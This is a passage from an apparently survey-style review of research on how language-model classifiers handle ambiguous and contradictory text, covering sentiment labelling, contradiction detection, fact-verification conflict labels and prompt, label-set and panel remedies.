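The probes did far better than the prompts. They reached 90% accuracy or more from the fifth layer on when applied to the last noun or the final punctuation mark. They reached 85% to 90% from the twelfth layer on when applied to the last token of the prompt, where the model starts to produce its answer. So the models often gave the wrong answer even though they held information that could separate the ambiguous sentences from the others.

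The experiment is too narrow to show that the models encode which sentences are ambiguous but fail to report it. It used 142 variants of the telescope sentence, whose labels depend largely on one noun, so a probe could succeed by learning that people look through telescopes and binoculars but not through books. A better test would be to train the probe on the telescope variants and try it on an unrelated ambiguity, such as "John and Anna are married". The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples while the prompted models were given none.

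The four models are also old and small. Each has roughly 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Mistral model dates from May 2024 and the Qwen model from September 2024. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the same Mistral model was the only one of 13 to fall clearly short of human levels of agreement. Current models may well be much better at spotting ambiguity.

Research on programming offers similar evidence. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) took descriptions of programming tasks from two standard tests and had GPT-4 rewrite them to be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Five researchers judged that 93% of the rewritten descriptions had the intended flaw, and the team edited the rest by hand until they passed.

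When Larbi and colleagues asked models to tell clear descriptions from unclear ones, the scores ranged from −0.1 to 0.55 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They conclude that models can't do this reliably, which is fair, though the best score is well above chance. If half the descriptions were clear and a model made equally many mistakes on both kinds, a score of 0.55 would mean it classified about 78% of them correctly.

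When the models wrote code from the unclear descriptions anyway, the share of tasks they solved fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. In one case, the original task was to compute the volume of a triangular prism. The "ambiguous" version described a three-sided form stretched across a distance, and a model wrote a function for the area of a triangle. A careful reader could work out that a prism was meant, so this description is arguably obscure rather than ambiguous. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the models didn't understand odd wording.

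### Shared ambiguity or unreliable models

Nakamura and colleagues think that ambiguity in the texts and codebooks causes much of the disagreement among both people and models. They found that a clearer codebook raised agreement in one of the tasks, which supports this view. They also think that a model that disagrees with a human coder on a disputed text isn't necessarily wrong.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, argues that the models are at fault. He asked models to sort the conditions in rules by whether a fixed check can settle them or they require judgement. A fixed check can settle whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgement. An automated system that enforces rules has to distinguish the two kinds because it can use a simple program for the first.

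GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and two Claude models labelled each condition "decidable" or "judgment". On easy items they agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

Rhodes argues that these conditions are not simply ambiguous. If they were, he says, the models should all hedge, show no particular lean, and keep their labels when the wording changes. Instead, GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 conditions decidable, while Llama labeled 145 decidable. Some models also changed their labels when a template reworded the conditions without changing their meaning. GPT-4o did so on 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the undisputed ones, and Claude Opus did so on 33% and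 5%.

This inference is weak. The experiment's instructions forbade hedging, so the models couldn't have expressed any uncertainty. Rhodes calls the labels confident, but he recorded only the labels, not their probabilities. A model that assigns "decidable" a probability of 51% gives the same output as one that assigns it 99%.

People also give confident but opposite answers to ambiguous questions. An American and a Dutch reader may confidently disagree about whether "Cheesehead" is an insult, because each sees only one meaning. Readers share doubt about an ambiguous text only when they notice more than one meaning.

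The pattern of labels also looks a lot like vagueness. Llama labeled 145 conditions decidable, including 39 of the 41 that GPT-4o did. If the two models had chosen independently, the overlap would have been about 26. They largely agree on which conditions are the most checkable but draw the line in different places, as people do with words like "tall".

The flips are consistent with both views. A condition close to a model's dividing line can easily cross it when the wording changes, and Nakamura and colleagues found the same sensitivity on texts that people disagreed about. The effect varies a lot. Under the same template, Llama flipped more often on undisputed conditions (27%) than on disputed ones (20%).

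Rhodes's better evidence is that the models' leanings change from one set of rules to another. On the regulations, GPT-4o was the most cautious model and called only 1% of the judgement conditions decidable. On 73 rules from a working credit agent, it was the most permissive of the four, at 71%. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they mention data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A model whose standard shifts with surface features like this is unreliable, even if the conditions are vague. But the agent's rules contained only 24 judgement conditions, and 20 of these were marked in the rule set for grading by "both" methods. Informed people might disagree about how to label those 20. If they are counted as decidable instead, GPT-4o is still the most permissive, but only four judgement conditions remain.

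Rhodes also tried more detailed instructions, with boundary rules and eight worked examples. The share of EU AI Act conditions that the models disputed fell from 65% to 34%. But across both sets of regulations, the models newly agreed on 71 conditions, and their shared label matched the reference label on only 57.7% of them. Rhodes concludes that the instructions produced agreement without accuracy. However, the reference labels came from another language model using a different scheme. In 29 of the 30 mismatches, the models chose "judgment" and the reference was "decidable", so the new instructions may simply have set a stricter standard. A different set of eight examples, equally correct, raised the match to 75.9%, which is more worrying.

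Some direct evidence on whether human ambiguity makes models uncertain comes from image classifiers. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human votes on the same pictures. In a set of facial expression photographs, all eight models gave the same label to 33.5% of the images even though people disagreed about them. In a set of everyday objects and animals, the figure was 50.4%. Across the two sets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55.

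The 50.4% figure is probably too high, because about 51 people labelled each object and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement. If each person mislabelled 1% of clear images, about 40% of those images would count as disputed. Each facial expression had at most ten votes, so mistakes matter less there. The models were also trained on one label per image, which encourages a confident answer even for a face that people read in two ways. Language models learn differently, so the numbers may not apply to them. Still, the result shows that people can disagree about an image while models are confident and agree with each other, which is the opposite of the assumption behind Rhodes's argument.

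Nakamura and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for the possibility that people and models have trouble with the same texts because those texts are difficult, for example because the relevant sentence is easy to miss in a long speech. Such a text has a right answer that careful reading would find. The drop in agreement among experts makes difficulty less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

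On balance, shared ambiguity seems the better explanation of where disagreement occurs, while unreliability explains part of what individual models do on those texts. Separating the two for Rhodes's conditions would require several informed people to label them independently, but so far he has human labels for only 53 rules, all from one annotator. He accepts that some conditions have no right label and says that a single model's confident answer is meaningless for those. This concedes much of the argument about causes, but he is still right that, in practice, a confident label from one model is weak evidence that the case was clear.

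### Ambiguous prompts in safety tests

If ambiguity causes errors in safety systems, failures should be more common on prompts whose intent is unclear. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 61 language-model configurations in ten languages on 315 prompts from MultiJail, a set of requests meant to draw harmful answers out of chatbots. For each prompt and language, they estimated a "cross-lingual safety gap", which is how much harder the prompt is to handle safely in that language than one would expect from the model's general safety, the prompt's difficulty in English and the language's overall difficulty.

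They then had GPT-5.2 rate each prompt on a five-point scale from adversarial to benign, and found no significant correlation with the gap. This is weak evidence against an effect of ambiguity. The most ambiguous prompts should be in the middle of the scale, and a correlation that measures a steady rise or fall could miss a peak in failures there. The gap also measures whether chatbots answered safely, not how often a safety classifier mislabels ambiguous prompts.

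Zhang and colleagues also had three judge models, acting as classifiers, grade the same responses. The judges disagreed on 17.7% of the 100 cases with the largest gaps and 9.8% of the rest, although the overall correlation between judge disagreement and gap size was very small (about 0.1).

GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, which is a problem because the test counts refusals as safe. Native speakers who worked with the prompts had separately pointed out one that seems harmless, which asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model that refuses to help with this gets the same score as one that refuses to help a thief.

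## How classifiers behave on contradictory text

A contradictory text can still be clear. Both halves of the tablets message are easy to understand, but they support opposite labels. Classifiers often return the label that one part supports, even when they can choose a label for conflicting text and can quote the evidence on both sides.

### Praise and complaint in the same review

Reviews are the most familiar example of contradictory text, because people often praise and criticise a thing in the same sentence. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested language models on nine tasks, including labelling excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The models matched the dataset's labels 92.25% to 95.25% of the time. The researchers found that most of the mismatched excerpts contained both praise and criticism.

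One example reads "light, cute and forgettable". The dataset labels it positive, but GLM-5.1, which scored highest on this task, labelled it negative. Its explanation was that "light" and "cute" are mild praise, outweighed by the strong negative judgement in "forgettable". GPT-5.4-mini gave the same label with a similar explanation.

The models' answer is at least as reasonable as the dataset's. Tichý and colleagues attribute the "positive" label to a human annotator, but by their own description the dataset's labels come from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that marks each critic's review as "fresh" or "rotten". The models received only the excerpt, while the label records whether the critic liked the film overall, and a critic can like a forgettable film.

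The task was also a forced choice, and the prompt had no rule for mixed reviews. Tichý and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from mixed sentiment, not from an underspecified prompt. These causes are hard to separate, though, because a prompt that doesn't explain how to weigh praise against criticism is underspecified for mixed reviews.

A simple model shows how either the praise or the criticism in a text can decide its label. Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability of "positive" with the same formula as a linear probe. If "light" and "cute" count +1 each and "forgettable" counts −2.5, the total is −0.5 and the probability of "positive" is 0.38, so the label is "negative". If "forgettable" counts −1.5 instead, the total is +0.5 and the probability is 0.62, so the label is "positive". A modest change in one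 word's weight reverses the label, and neither label shows that the text contained both praise and criticism. Language models don't actually keep such a tally. GLM-5.1's explanation has the same form, but the model may have produced it to fit the label rather than used that reasoning to choose the label.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers tend to label text as negative when it contains both praise and complaints. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 French product reviews from Amazon, of which 250 were positive (four or five stars) and 250 were negative (one or two stars). Each model classified 248 of the negative reviews correctly, but only 229 to 236 of the positive ones.

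Of the 14 to 21 positive reviews that each model misclassified as negative, 67% to 79% contained markers such as "mais" (but), "problème" (problem) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). Rajiv and colleagues think the models gave too much weight to explicit negative words and too little to the reviewer's overall satisfaction. But these percentages represent only 11 to 14 reviews per model, which the researchers coded informally. They also mean little unless we know how often the same markers appear in the positive reviews that the models classified correctly, because "mais" is a very common word that a happy customer might well use.

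The imbalance in errors is better evidence, since each model misclassified only 2 negative reviews. But the imbalance may come from the reviews themselves. Buyers who give four stars often explain what was wrong with the product, while buyers who give one star have little reason to praise it. Even a classifier that weighed praise and complaints equally would then mistake more positive reviews for negative than the reverse. The same three models showed no significant bias on 500 Japanese reviews, so the French result doesn't establish that classifiers generally give complaints more weight than praise.

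A smaller model, mDeBERTa, made the opposite mistake in Japanese. It classifies a review by scoring how strongly the review implies the sentence "The sentiment is negative" or "The sentiment is positive". It called 39 of the 250 negative Japanese reviews positive, and 97% of these phrased their criticism indirectly or framed it with praise. A typical one would begin with "The design is good, but..." and go on to describe a product failure. The three larger models correctly labelled 82% to 85% of the same reviews. The label a mixed review receives therefore depends on the model and on how the writer expresses the complaint.

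### Finding a contradiction in a document

Tan and colleagues tested whether two models from 2024 could find contradictions in ContraDoc, the collection of documents in which half contain one inserted inconsistent sentence. They asked the models to say whether each document contradicted itself and, if so, to quote the conflicting sentences.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory documents flagged | 76.3% | 61.6% |
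| Consistent documents flagged | 39.9% | 25.4% |
| Contradictory documents in which the model quoted the inserted sentence | 53.6% | 41.2% |

GPT-4o would be nearly useless for searching ordinary documents because it raises so many false alarms. If 5% of the documents in an archive contained contradictions, about nine in ten of the documents it flagged would contain none.

Some of GPT-4o's correct flags were probably lucky too. It failed to quote the inserted sentence in about 30% of the contradictory documents it flagged, so it may have flagged those for another reason. If it raised false alarms on contradictory documents as often as on consistent ones, it would have needed to detect only about 61% of the real contradictions to flag 76.3% of the contradictory documents.

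Tan and colleagues also tried deleting the quoted sentences and asking again until the model reported no more contradictions. With this method, GPT-4o found 63.4% of the inserted sentences, up from 53.6%, but it quoted more than six sentences per document, up from about two, so a human reader would have more to check. ContraDoc may also contain contradictions that comparing sentences would not reveal, because one of its eight types covers disagreement with facts about the outside world.

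Documents can also contradict each other. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program looks up documents and passes them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, built 1,867 sets of documents to test whether models notice when the documents disagree. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write contradictions into 1,167 of the sets, within one document, between two, or across three.

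The contradictions across three documents are the subtlest. In one example, the first document states that the Smith family always takes a tropical holiday in winter, and the second that the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter. These statements seem to conflict only when a third document adds that the family takes just one holiday a year. Even then, all three could be true if the Smiths live near a ski slope and can ski without taking a holiday.

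Gokul and colleagues tested how well two Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models detect contradictions, and found high precision but low recall. The precision looks better than it should because most of the sets were contradictory, so flagging every set would have given a precision of 62.5%.

The low recall contrasts with GPT-4o's tendency to flag too much on ContraDoc. The two tests used different models, prompts and amounts of text, so it isn't clear which of these accounts for the difference. The prompt can matter a good deal, since asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the Claude models and hurt the larger Llama model.

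People missed many of these contradictions as well. Two expert annotators examined 140 of the contradictory sets and identified 84 of the 100 contradictions that involved one or two documents, but only 17 of the 40 that involved three. Gokul and colleagues see this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle. Some of them may also not be contradictions, in which case a model that finds no conflict is correct. In one of the paper's examples, the two supposedly incompatible documents are identical, though this may be a printing error.

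Newer models may be much better at detecting conflicts. The next experiment suggests that, at least when the evidence is short, models from 2026 often can find the conflict but don't report it.

### Taking a side when a label for conflict is available

Fact-verification classifiers can usually report conflicting evidence. AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, uses four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last two do not indicate whether the claim is true or false.

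Early systems handled the conflict label badly. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, describe a system based on GPT-4o that came third in a 2024 fact-checking competition. The system did worst on the conflict class, with an F1 near zero. They also tried statistically combining GPT-4o's ratings with those of a smaller classifier, but the combination never returned either non-directional label. The system had to find its own evidence, so it may sometimes have seen only one side.

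Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, removed that excuse by giving each model the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected. The test used 285 claims, of which 150 had the conflict label, 35 had too little evidence, 50 were supported and 50 were refuted. The prompt also pushed the models towards the right answer. It described when to use "conflicting", told them not to reduce a conflicting case to "refutes", and gave three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". (A plainer prompt made the errors considerably more common.)

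Xu calls it a "cherry-pick override" when a model answers "supports" or "refutes" for a claim that the dataset labels "conflicting". All four recent models that Xu tested did this often, both on AVeriTeC and on the 100 conflicting claims in VitaminC-Mixed, whose conflicts were deliberately constructed.

| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims, AVeriTeC | Took a side on conflicting claims, VitaminC-Mixed | Answered "conflicting" on supported or refuted claims, AVeriTeC |
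|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 36.0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 38.0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 38.0% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 24.0% | 4% |

Mistral Small 4 looks best on AVeriTeC, partly because it answers "conflicting" more freely. It was also the most likely to give that answer when the evidence pointed one way. Claude Sonnet 5 seems better than gpt-oss-120b at telling conflicting evidence from one-sided evidence on AVeriTeC. Both rarely labeled one-sided evidence "conflicting", but gpt-oss-120b failed to use the label for conflicting evidence far more often.

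The ranking is different on VitaminC-Mixed, where gpt-oss-120b took a side least often, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. Taking a side may also be right in some cases on this dataset, because its sources are Wikipedia articles from before and after an edit, and the newer version may be a correction. Xu has not measured how many of the conflicts come from corrections.

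The results for gpt-oss-120b also depend on which service hosts it. Xu sent the same AVeriTeC prompts to the same model through another hosting service, and 22% of the verdicts changed. The model took a side on 48.3% of the conflicting claims on the original service and 38.8% on the other. Xu didn't rerun the prompts on either service, so some of this difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

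### The face-mask claim

One AVeriTeC claim is that "face masks cause hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen in the body. Part of the evidence refutes this for healthy people. According to another part, wearing an N-95 mask for a long time could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with existing lung disease. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting".

Xu gave this claim to an older panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which decides by majority vote. The panel answered "refutes", and the models' average reported confidence was 0.96, so a confidence threshold would be very unlikely to have caught the error. Across the 150 conflicting claims, the panel took a side on 18.7%.

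The panel broke the prompt's rules, but its answer is easy to defend because the claim is ambiguous, and whether the evidence conflicts depends on how one reads the claim. If it means that masks cause hypoxia in people generally, the evidence refutes it, despite an exception for some patients. If it means that masks can cause hypoxia in somebody, the exception gives it some support, though even that is doubtful, since too much carbon dioxide is not the same as too little oxygen.

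In a clearer case from Xu, the claim is that "chain migration" lets one person bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, an immigrant can't directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor siblings. The panel again answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.91. That answer is harder to defend, because "chain migration" means sponsoring relatives one after another.

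### Recognising a conflict and ignoring it

A model might give a one-sided verdict because it failed to detect the opposing evidence. To test this, Xu gave each of the four recent models the AVeriTeC claims and evidence again, in a new conversation without its earlier verdict or the list of labels. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support for the claim and material refutation of it. The model had to quote a passage for each side, and a side without a quotation didn't count.

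Before running the test, Xu set conditions for trusting its results. A model had to report a conflict for at least 70% of the claims it had correctly labelled "conflicting", and for fewer than 50% of the one-sided claims it had judged correctly. It also had to report a conflict clearly more often for claims where it had wrongly taken a side than for the one-sided claims. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met these conditions. The other two models reported a conflict for only 54% and 56% of the claims they had labelled "conflicting", so their results can't settle the question.

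GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims (66%) where it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62%). On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, the two models reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, so they weren't simply answering yes to whatever the question suggested.

This rules out the idea that these two models take sides mainly because they can't recognise conflicting evidence, though that could explain some of their errors. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 79% of the claims it had correctly labelled "conflicting", not much more than the 66% for those it had mislabelled.

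The test doesn't show that the models detected the conflict when they gave their original verdicts, because the new question directed them to it. A second experiment comes closer to showing this. Xu had each model list the evidence for and against a claim, then give a verdict with the list available. When GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side, its list included evidence against its verdict in 18 of 27 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33. The lists typically contained two such items, so the contrary evidence was usually more than one stray remark. But making the list changed the task, and the models may not identify evidence on both sides without being asked to.

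It is also unclear why recognising the conflict doesn't change the label. "Override" suggests that the model found a conflict and disregarded it. The model may instead have weighed the two sides and judged one much stronger, as GLM-5.1 described doing with "forgettable". A person can acknowledge evidence against a claim and still reasonably believe it. In Xu's experiment this would still violate the instructions, which required "conflicting" whenever the evidence both supported and refuted the same part of a claim. But the remedy would then be a clearer rule about how much opposing evidence is enough for that label.

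Token probabilities can't show when the model settles on a label. Xu examined them at the point where gpt-oss-120b writes its verdict, and the chosen label always had a probability of at least 0.99998. In all 57 cases in this run where the model wrongly chose a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens.

The model may still have considered the label. The prompt asks for a few sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and once the model has written that the answer is "refutes", it copies that conclusion into the verdict. A probability read at that point measures how well the label fits the preceding text and reveals little about how close the decision was. The same problem would affect any operator who tries to detect contradictory inputs from label probabilities when the model reasons first.

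### Doubts about the conflict labels

Xu's error rates depend on the accuracy of AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has independently confirmed the conflict labels. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well across all four labels, with a kappa of 0.619. But most claims in the dataset are labelled supported or refuted, so agreement on the conflicting ones could be poor despite the overall kappa.

Xu started a human check but didn't finish it. Two reviewers independently labelled the same 20 claims using written rules. One judged three claims to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, with no overlap. More than half of the 285 claims in Xu's sample have the conflict label, so about ten of the 20 would have had it if they were typical of the sample.

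The disagreement may arise partly because some of the claims are ambiguous or vague. One person read the same 20 claims without the evidence and judged 9 of them too indefinite to be true or false. Four of the 9 gave no time period, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying them. A model that takes a side on such a claim may have picked a reading under which the evidence points one way.

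The label also covers both conflicting evidence and cherry-picked claims. A cherry-picked claim may be literally true but misleading because it leaves out context, and in that case the evidence doesn't have to contradict itself. A classifier that answered "supports" would break the task's rules, even though it had ignored no evidence against the literal claim.

Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, but they make it doubtful that the models were really mistaken on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. Xu therefore describes all the rates as relative to the dataset's labels.

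### Similar errors when evidence is missing

The models also answer "supports" or "refutes" when there is too little evidence for either. The four models did so on 8.6% to 28.6% of the 35 AVeriTeC claims with insufficient evidence. With so few claims, only a rough comparison with the conflicting-evidence claims is possible. On VitaminC-Mixed, three of the four models gave one of these answers more often when evidence was missing than when it conflicted, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so equally often.

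The models don't seem to confuse two-sided evidence with too little evidence. In the recognition test, they reported two-sided evidence for only 6% to 14% of the AVeriTeC claims that had too little evidence. They tend to underuse both non-directional labels.

Xu mentions a possible explanation from research on why language models make things up. Training and testing often reward correct answers and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model does better by guessing. AVeriTeC creates a weak incentive of this kind, because only 38 of the 500 claims in its development set have the conflict label. A system that never used that label could still be right 92% of the time. Xu didn't test whether such incentives cause the errors.

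Xu still thinks conflict deserves separate treatment, because more evidence can fill a gap but can't fix an error the model makes when it already has both sides. Xu is right about the error, since a model that ignores half of its evidence may do the same with a longer list. But more evidence can sometimes resolve the conflict, for example by showing that one source is out of date. In the face-mask case, blood oxygen measurements from lung patients wearing N-95 masks would help show whether the exception supports the claim.

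## How instructions, label sets and training change the behaviour

If a classifier handles ambiguous or contradictory texts badly, its operator can rewrite the rules, change the list of labels, filter the verdicts or retrain the model. Researchers have tried all of these, and most of the gains came with new errors on clear texts.

### Clearer rules

The codebook is the easiest thing to change. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one after their three human coders agreed poorly on whether texts concerned the domestic politics of a foreign adversary. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. The coders and the 13 models then labelled the same texts again. Agreement among the coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders.

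The human gain is probably a little inflated, because the coders were also the paper's authors. They knew what the new rules were meant to achieve and had seen the texts before. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the written rules helped. But part of the models' improvement may have come from the coders' labels becoming more consistent and therefore easier to match.

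Two small models from 2024, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less with the coders under the new codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to apply longer, more complex rules consistently. The result comes from only one task, but it is a good reason to test a revised policy on the model that will use it, even if people find the new version easier. Explicit rules also mattered more than prompting techniques such as giving the model a role.

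For new projects, Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample by hand and fixing the rules that cause trouble. They then recommend running several models on more texts, reviewing those on which the models disagree, and revising the rules until clearer wording no longer settles the disagreements. The random sample can catch texts that people disagree about but models don't.

### Finding unclear rules by applying them to cases

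It can be hard to see that a rule is unclear by reading it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure called DELTA, which tests a policy on concrete cases. Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about each case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? The answers combine into one judgement:

$$x = \frac{q + (1 - q')}{2}$$

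Here $q$ is 1 if the rater answers that the policy permits the case, and $q'$ is 1 if the rater answers that the policy prohibits it; each is 0 otherwise. A rater who thinks the case is permitted therefore gives $x = 1$, one who thinks it is prohibited gives $x = 0$, and one who answers no to both questions gives $x = 0.5$. Dong and colleagues give the example of a policy that students cannot use AI for their homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material.

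If $\bar{x}$ is the average judgement across raters, the disagreement on a case is

$$d = 4\bar{x}(1 - \bar{x})$$

A case's $d$ is 0 if all raters think the policy permits the case, 0.64 if eight out of ten think so and two think the policy prohibits it, and 1 if they split evenly. The policy's DELTA score is the average of $d$ over all cases.

The disagreement on a case is also 1 if every rater answers no to both questions. Dong and colleagues count this as ambiguity because nobody can tell what the policy implies. That seems reasonable for the homework policy, but a parking policy would also get the maximum score on cases about free speech, even though nobody would call it unclear. The measure therefore works only with cases that the policy is supposed to cover. Splitting the score into a part due to undecided raters and a part due to raters who contradict each other helps the policy's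 editor distinguish a gap in the rules from a dispute about them.

Dong and colleagues also built a cheaper version that uses language models as raters. GPT-5 generates opposed pairs of raters, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes a paragraph about each rater's values and answers the questions from that rater's point of view. GPT-5 can also write the cases by looking for situations that comply with one policy and violate another.

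To check the simulated raters against people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies on campus speech and applied them to 20 real controversies. Thirty Americans, balanced between Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated each policy. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This correlation is only moderate and comes from a single subject area, but it is far higher than the weak one obtained by asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7.

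Direct ratings did much worse on another set of 20 policies, modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Dong and colleagues designed ten so that raters would agree on how they apply and ten so that they would disagree. DELTA with simulated raters ranked the ten consensus policies as the least ambiguous. The direct ratings put the policies in almost the reverse order, even when the prompt told the model to imagine cases and consider how much people would disagree about them.

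The likely reason is that a direct rating depends on how clear the wording seems. "Remove all extremist content immediately" sounds firm, but moderators would disagree about which posts are extremist. "Posts should generally be no longer than a page or so" sounds loose, though people would agree about nearly every post. Dong and colleagues built their set around this mismatch to expose the weakness, so the result doesn't mean that direct ratings are usually backwards. They also don't claim that DELTA would still work on a set designed to make it fail.

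DELTA scores are comparable only when they come from the same cases and raters. An operator could use them to choose between two drafts of a moderation policy, but not to set a general pass mark.

### Adding a label for conflicting evidence

Clearer rules can't make a classifier report a conflict if the label set has no label for one. Xu tested this by offering only "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". On the AVeriTeC claims whose evidence the dataset labels "conflicting", Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "supports" or "refutes" 84.0% of the time, and the three-model panel that judged the face-mask claim did so 88.7% of the time. On VitaminC-Mixed, Haiku and the panel each did so 77% of the time.

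Adding a "conflicting" label helped, but the wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. Xu tested four recent models with three prompts that used the same four labels. The bare prompt explained each label in one clause. The medium prompt defined "conflicting" properly and instructed the model not to label mixed cases "refutes". The full prompt, used for the main results, added four conditions for choosing the "conflicting" label and three worked examples.

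| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims, bare prompt | Medium prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.4% | about 34% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.1% | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.3% | 46.7% | 21.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 needed only the definition and the instruction. The other two models also needed the conditions and examples.

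Xu describes the new label as the largest single improvement in the study, because the panel's rate fell from 88.7% to 18.7% when the label was available. But the panel received the full prompt along with the label, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Results from the bare prompt suggest that naming the label accounts for less than half of the drop, although they come from different models.

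The full prompt also led models to wrongly label one-sided claims "conflicting" more often than the bare prompt did. The increase per 100 one-sided claims was 15 for Mistral Small 4, 9 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 for gpt-oss-120b. Xu says in one passage that the full prompt produced fewer of these errors, but this seems to be a mistake, since the paper's figures and another passage show an increase.

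The best prompt depends on how common conflicting claims are and how serious each kind of mistake is. In Xu's sample, more than half of the claims are labelled "conflicting". There, the full prompt prevented 51 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims by GPT-5.6 Terra and added 9 false "conflicting" labels. AVeriTeC's development set has only 38 conflicting claims out of 500, and 427 claims with one-sided evidence. If the error rates stayed the same, the full prompt would prevent about 13 wrong verdicts by GPT-5.6 Terra on that set and add about 38. For Claude Sonnet 5, it would prevent about 13 and add about 13.

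### Panels, checkers and lists of evidence

Xu also tried several ways to correct the panel's verdicts. All of them used the four labels and the full prompt.

| Method | Took a side, out of 150 conflicting claims | Correct, out of 100 one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 28 | 78 |
| "Conflicting" if any judge chooses it | 15 | 67 |
| Majority vote, only if average confidence is at least 0.90 | 16 | 65 |
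| Majority vote, unless a checker finds mixed evidence | 15 | 65 |
| Checker, and confidence of at least 0.85 | 13 | 64 |

Each of these methods prevents 12 to 15 wrong verdicts on conflicting claims and loses 11 to 14 correct ones on one-sided claims. The losses are less serious when the system gives no verdict because its confidence is too low, since a person can still decide the claim correctly. The "any judge" rule and the checker instead label the claim "conflicting", which is wrong if the evidence is one-sided.

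A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the judges make different ones. In 14 of the 27 wrong verdicts for which Xu had all three votes, all the judges chose the same side. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted. One of these 13 verdicts was on the claim that waving the British flag will lead to arrest for breach of the peace. According to the evidence, this is not generally an offence, but police in Northern Ireland treat some flag displays as a public-order matter. One judge answered "conflicting" and the other two answered "refutes".

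The checker is Claude Haiku 4.5, also one of the panel's judges, prompted to split the claim into parts and decide for each part whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or does both. When it gave verdicts alone, it was right on only 39 of the 100 one-sided claims. It did better as a veto over the panel, but it found mixed evidence in only 13 of the 28 conflicting claims on which the panel took a side, and it reported mixed evidence for 21 of the 100 one-sided claims.

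One of the checker's mistakes concerned a claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence overwhelmingly supported the claim, but the checker found mixed evidence for a minor part of it and blocked the correct verdict. One of the vetoes that Xu counts as a success is also debatable. The claim was that Shazad Latif is of Pakistani descent, and the evidence described his descent as mixed Pakistani in one place and mixed South Asian in another. Those descriptions are compatible, since Pakistan is in South Asia.

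The checker adds some information that confidence lacks. Xu fitted a statistical model to predict which one-sided verdicts were on conflicting claims, and its average precision rose from 0.46 with confidence alone to 0.59 with confidence and the checker. But the combination did not reliably beat a confidence threshold when both systems had to answer the same number of claims.

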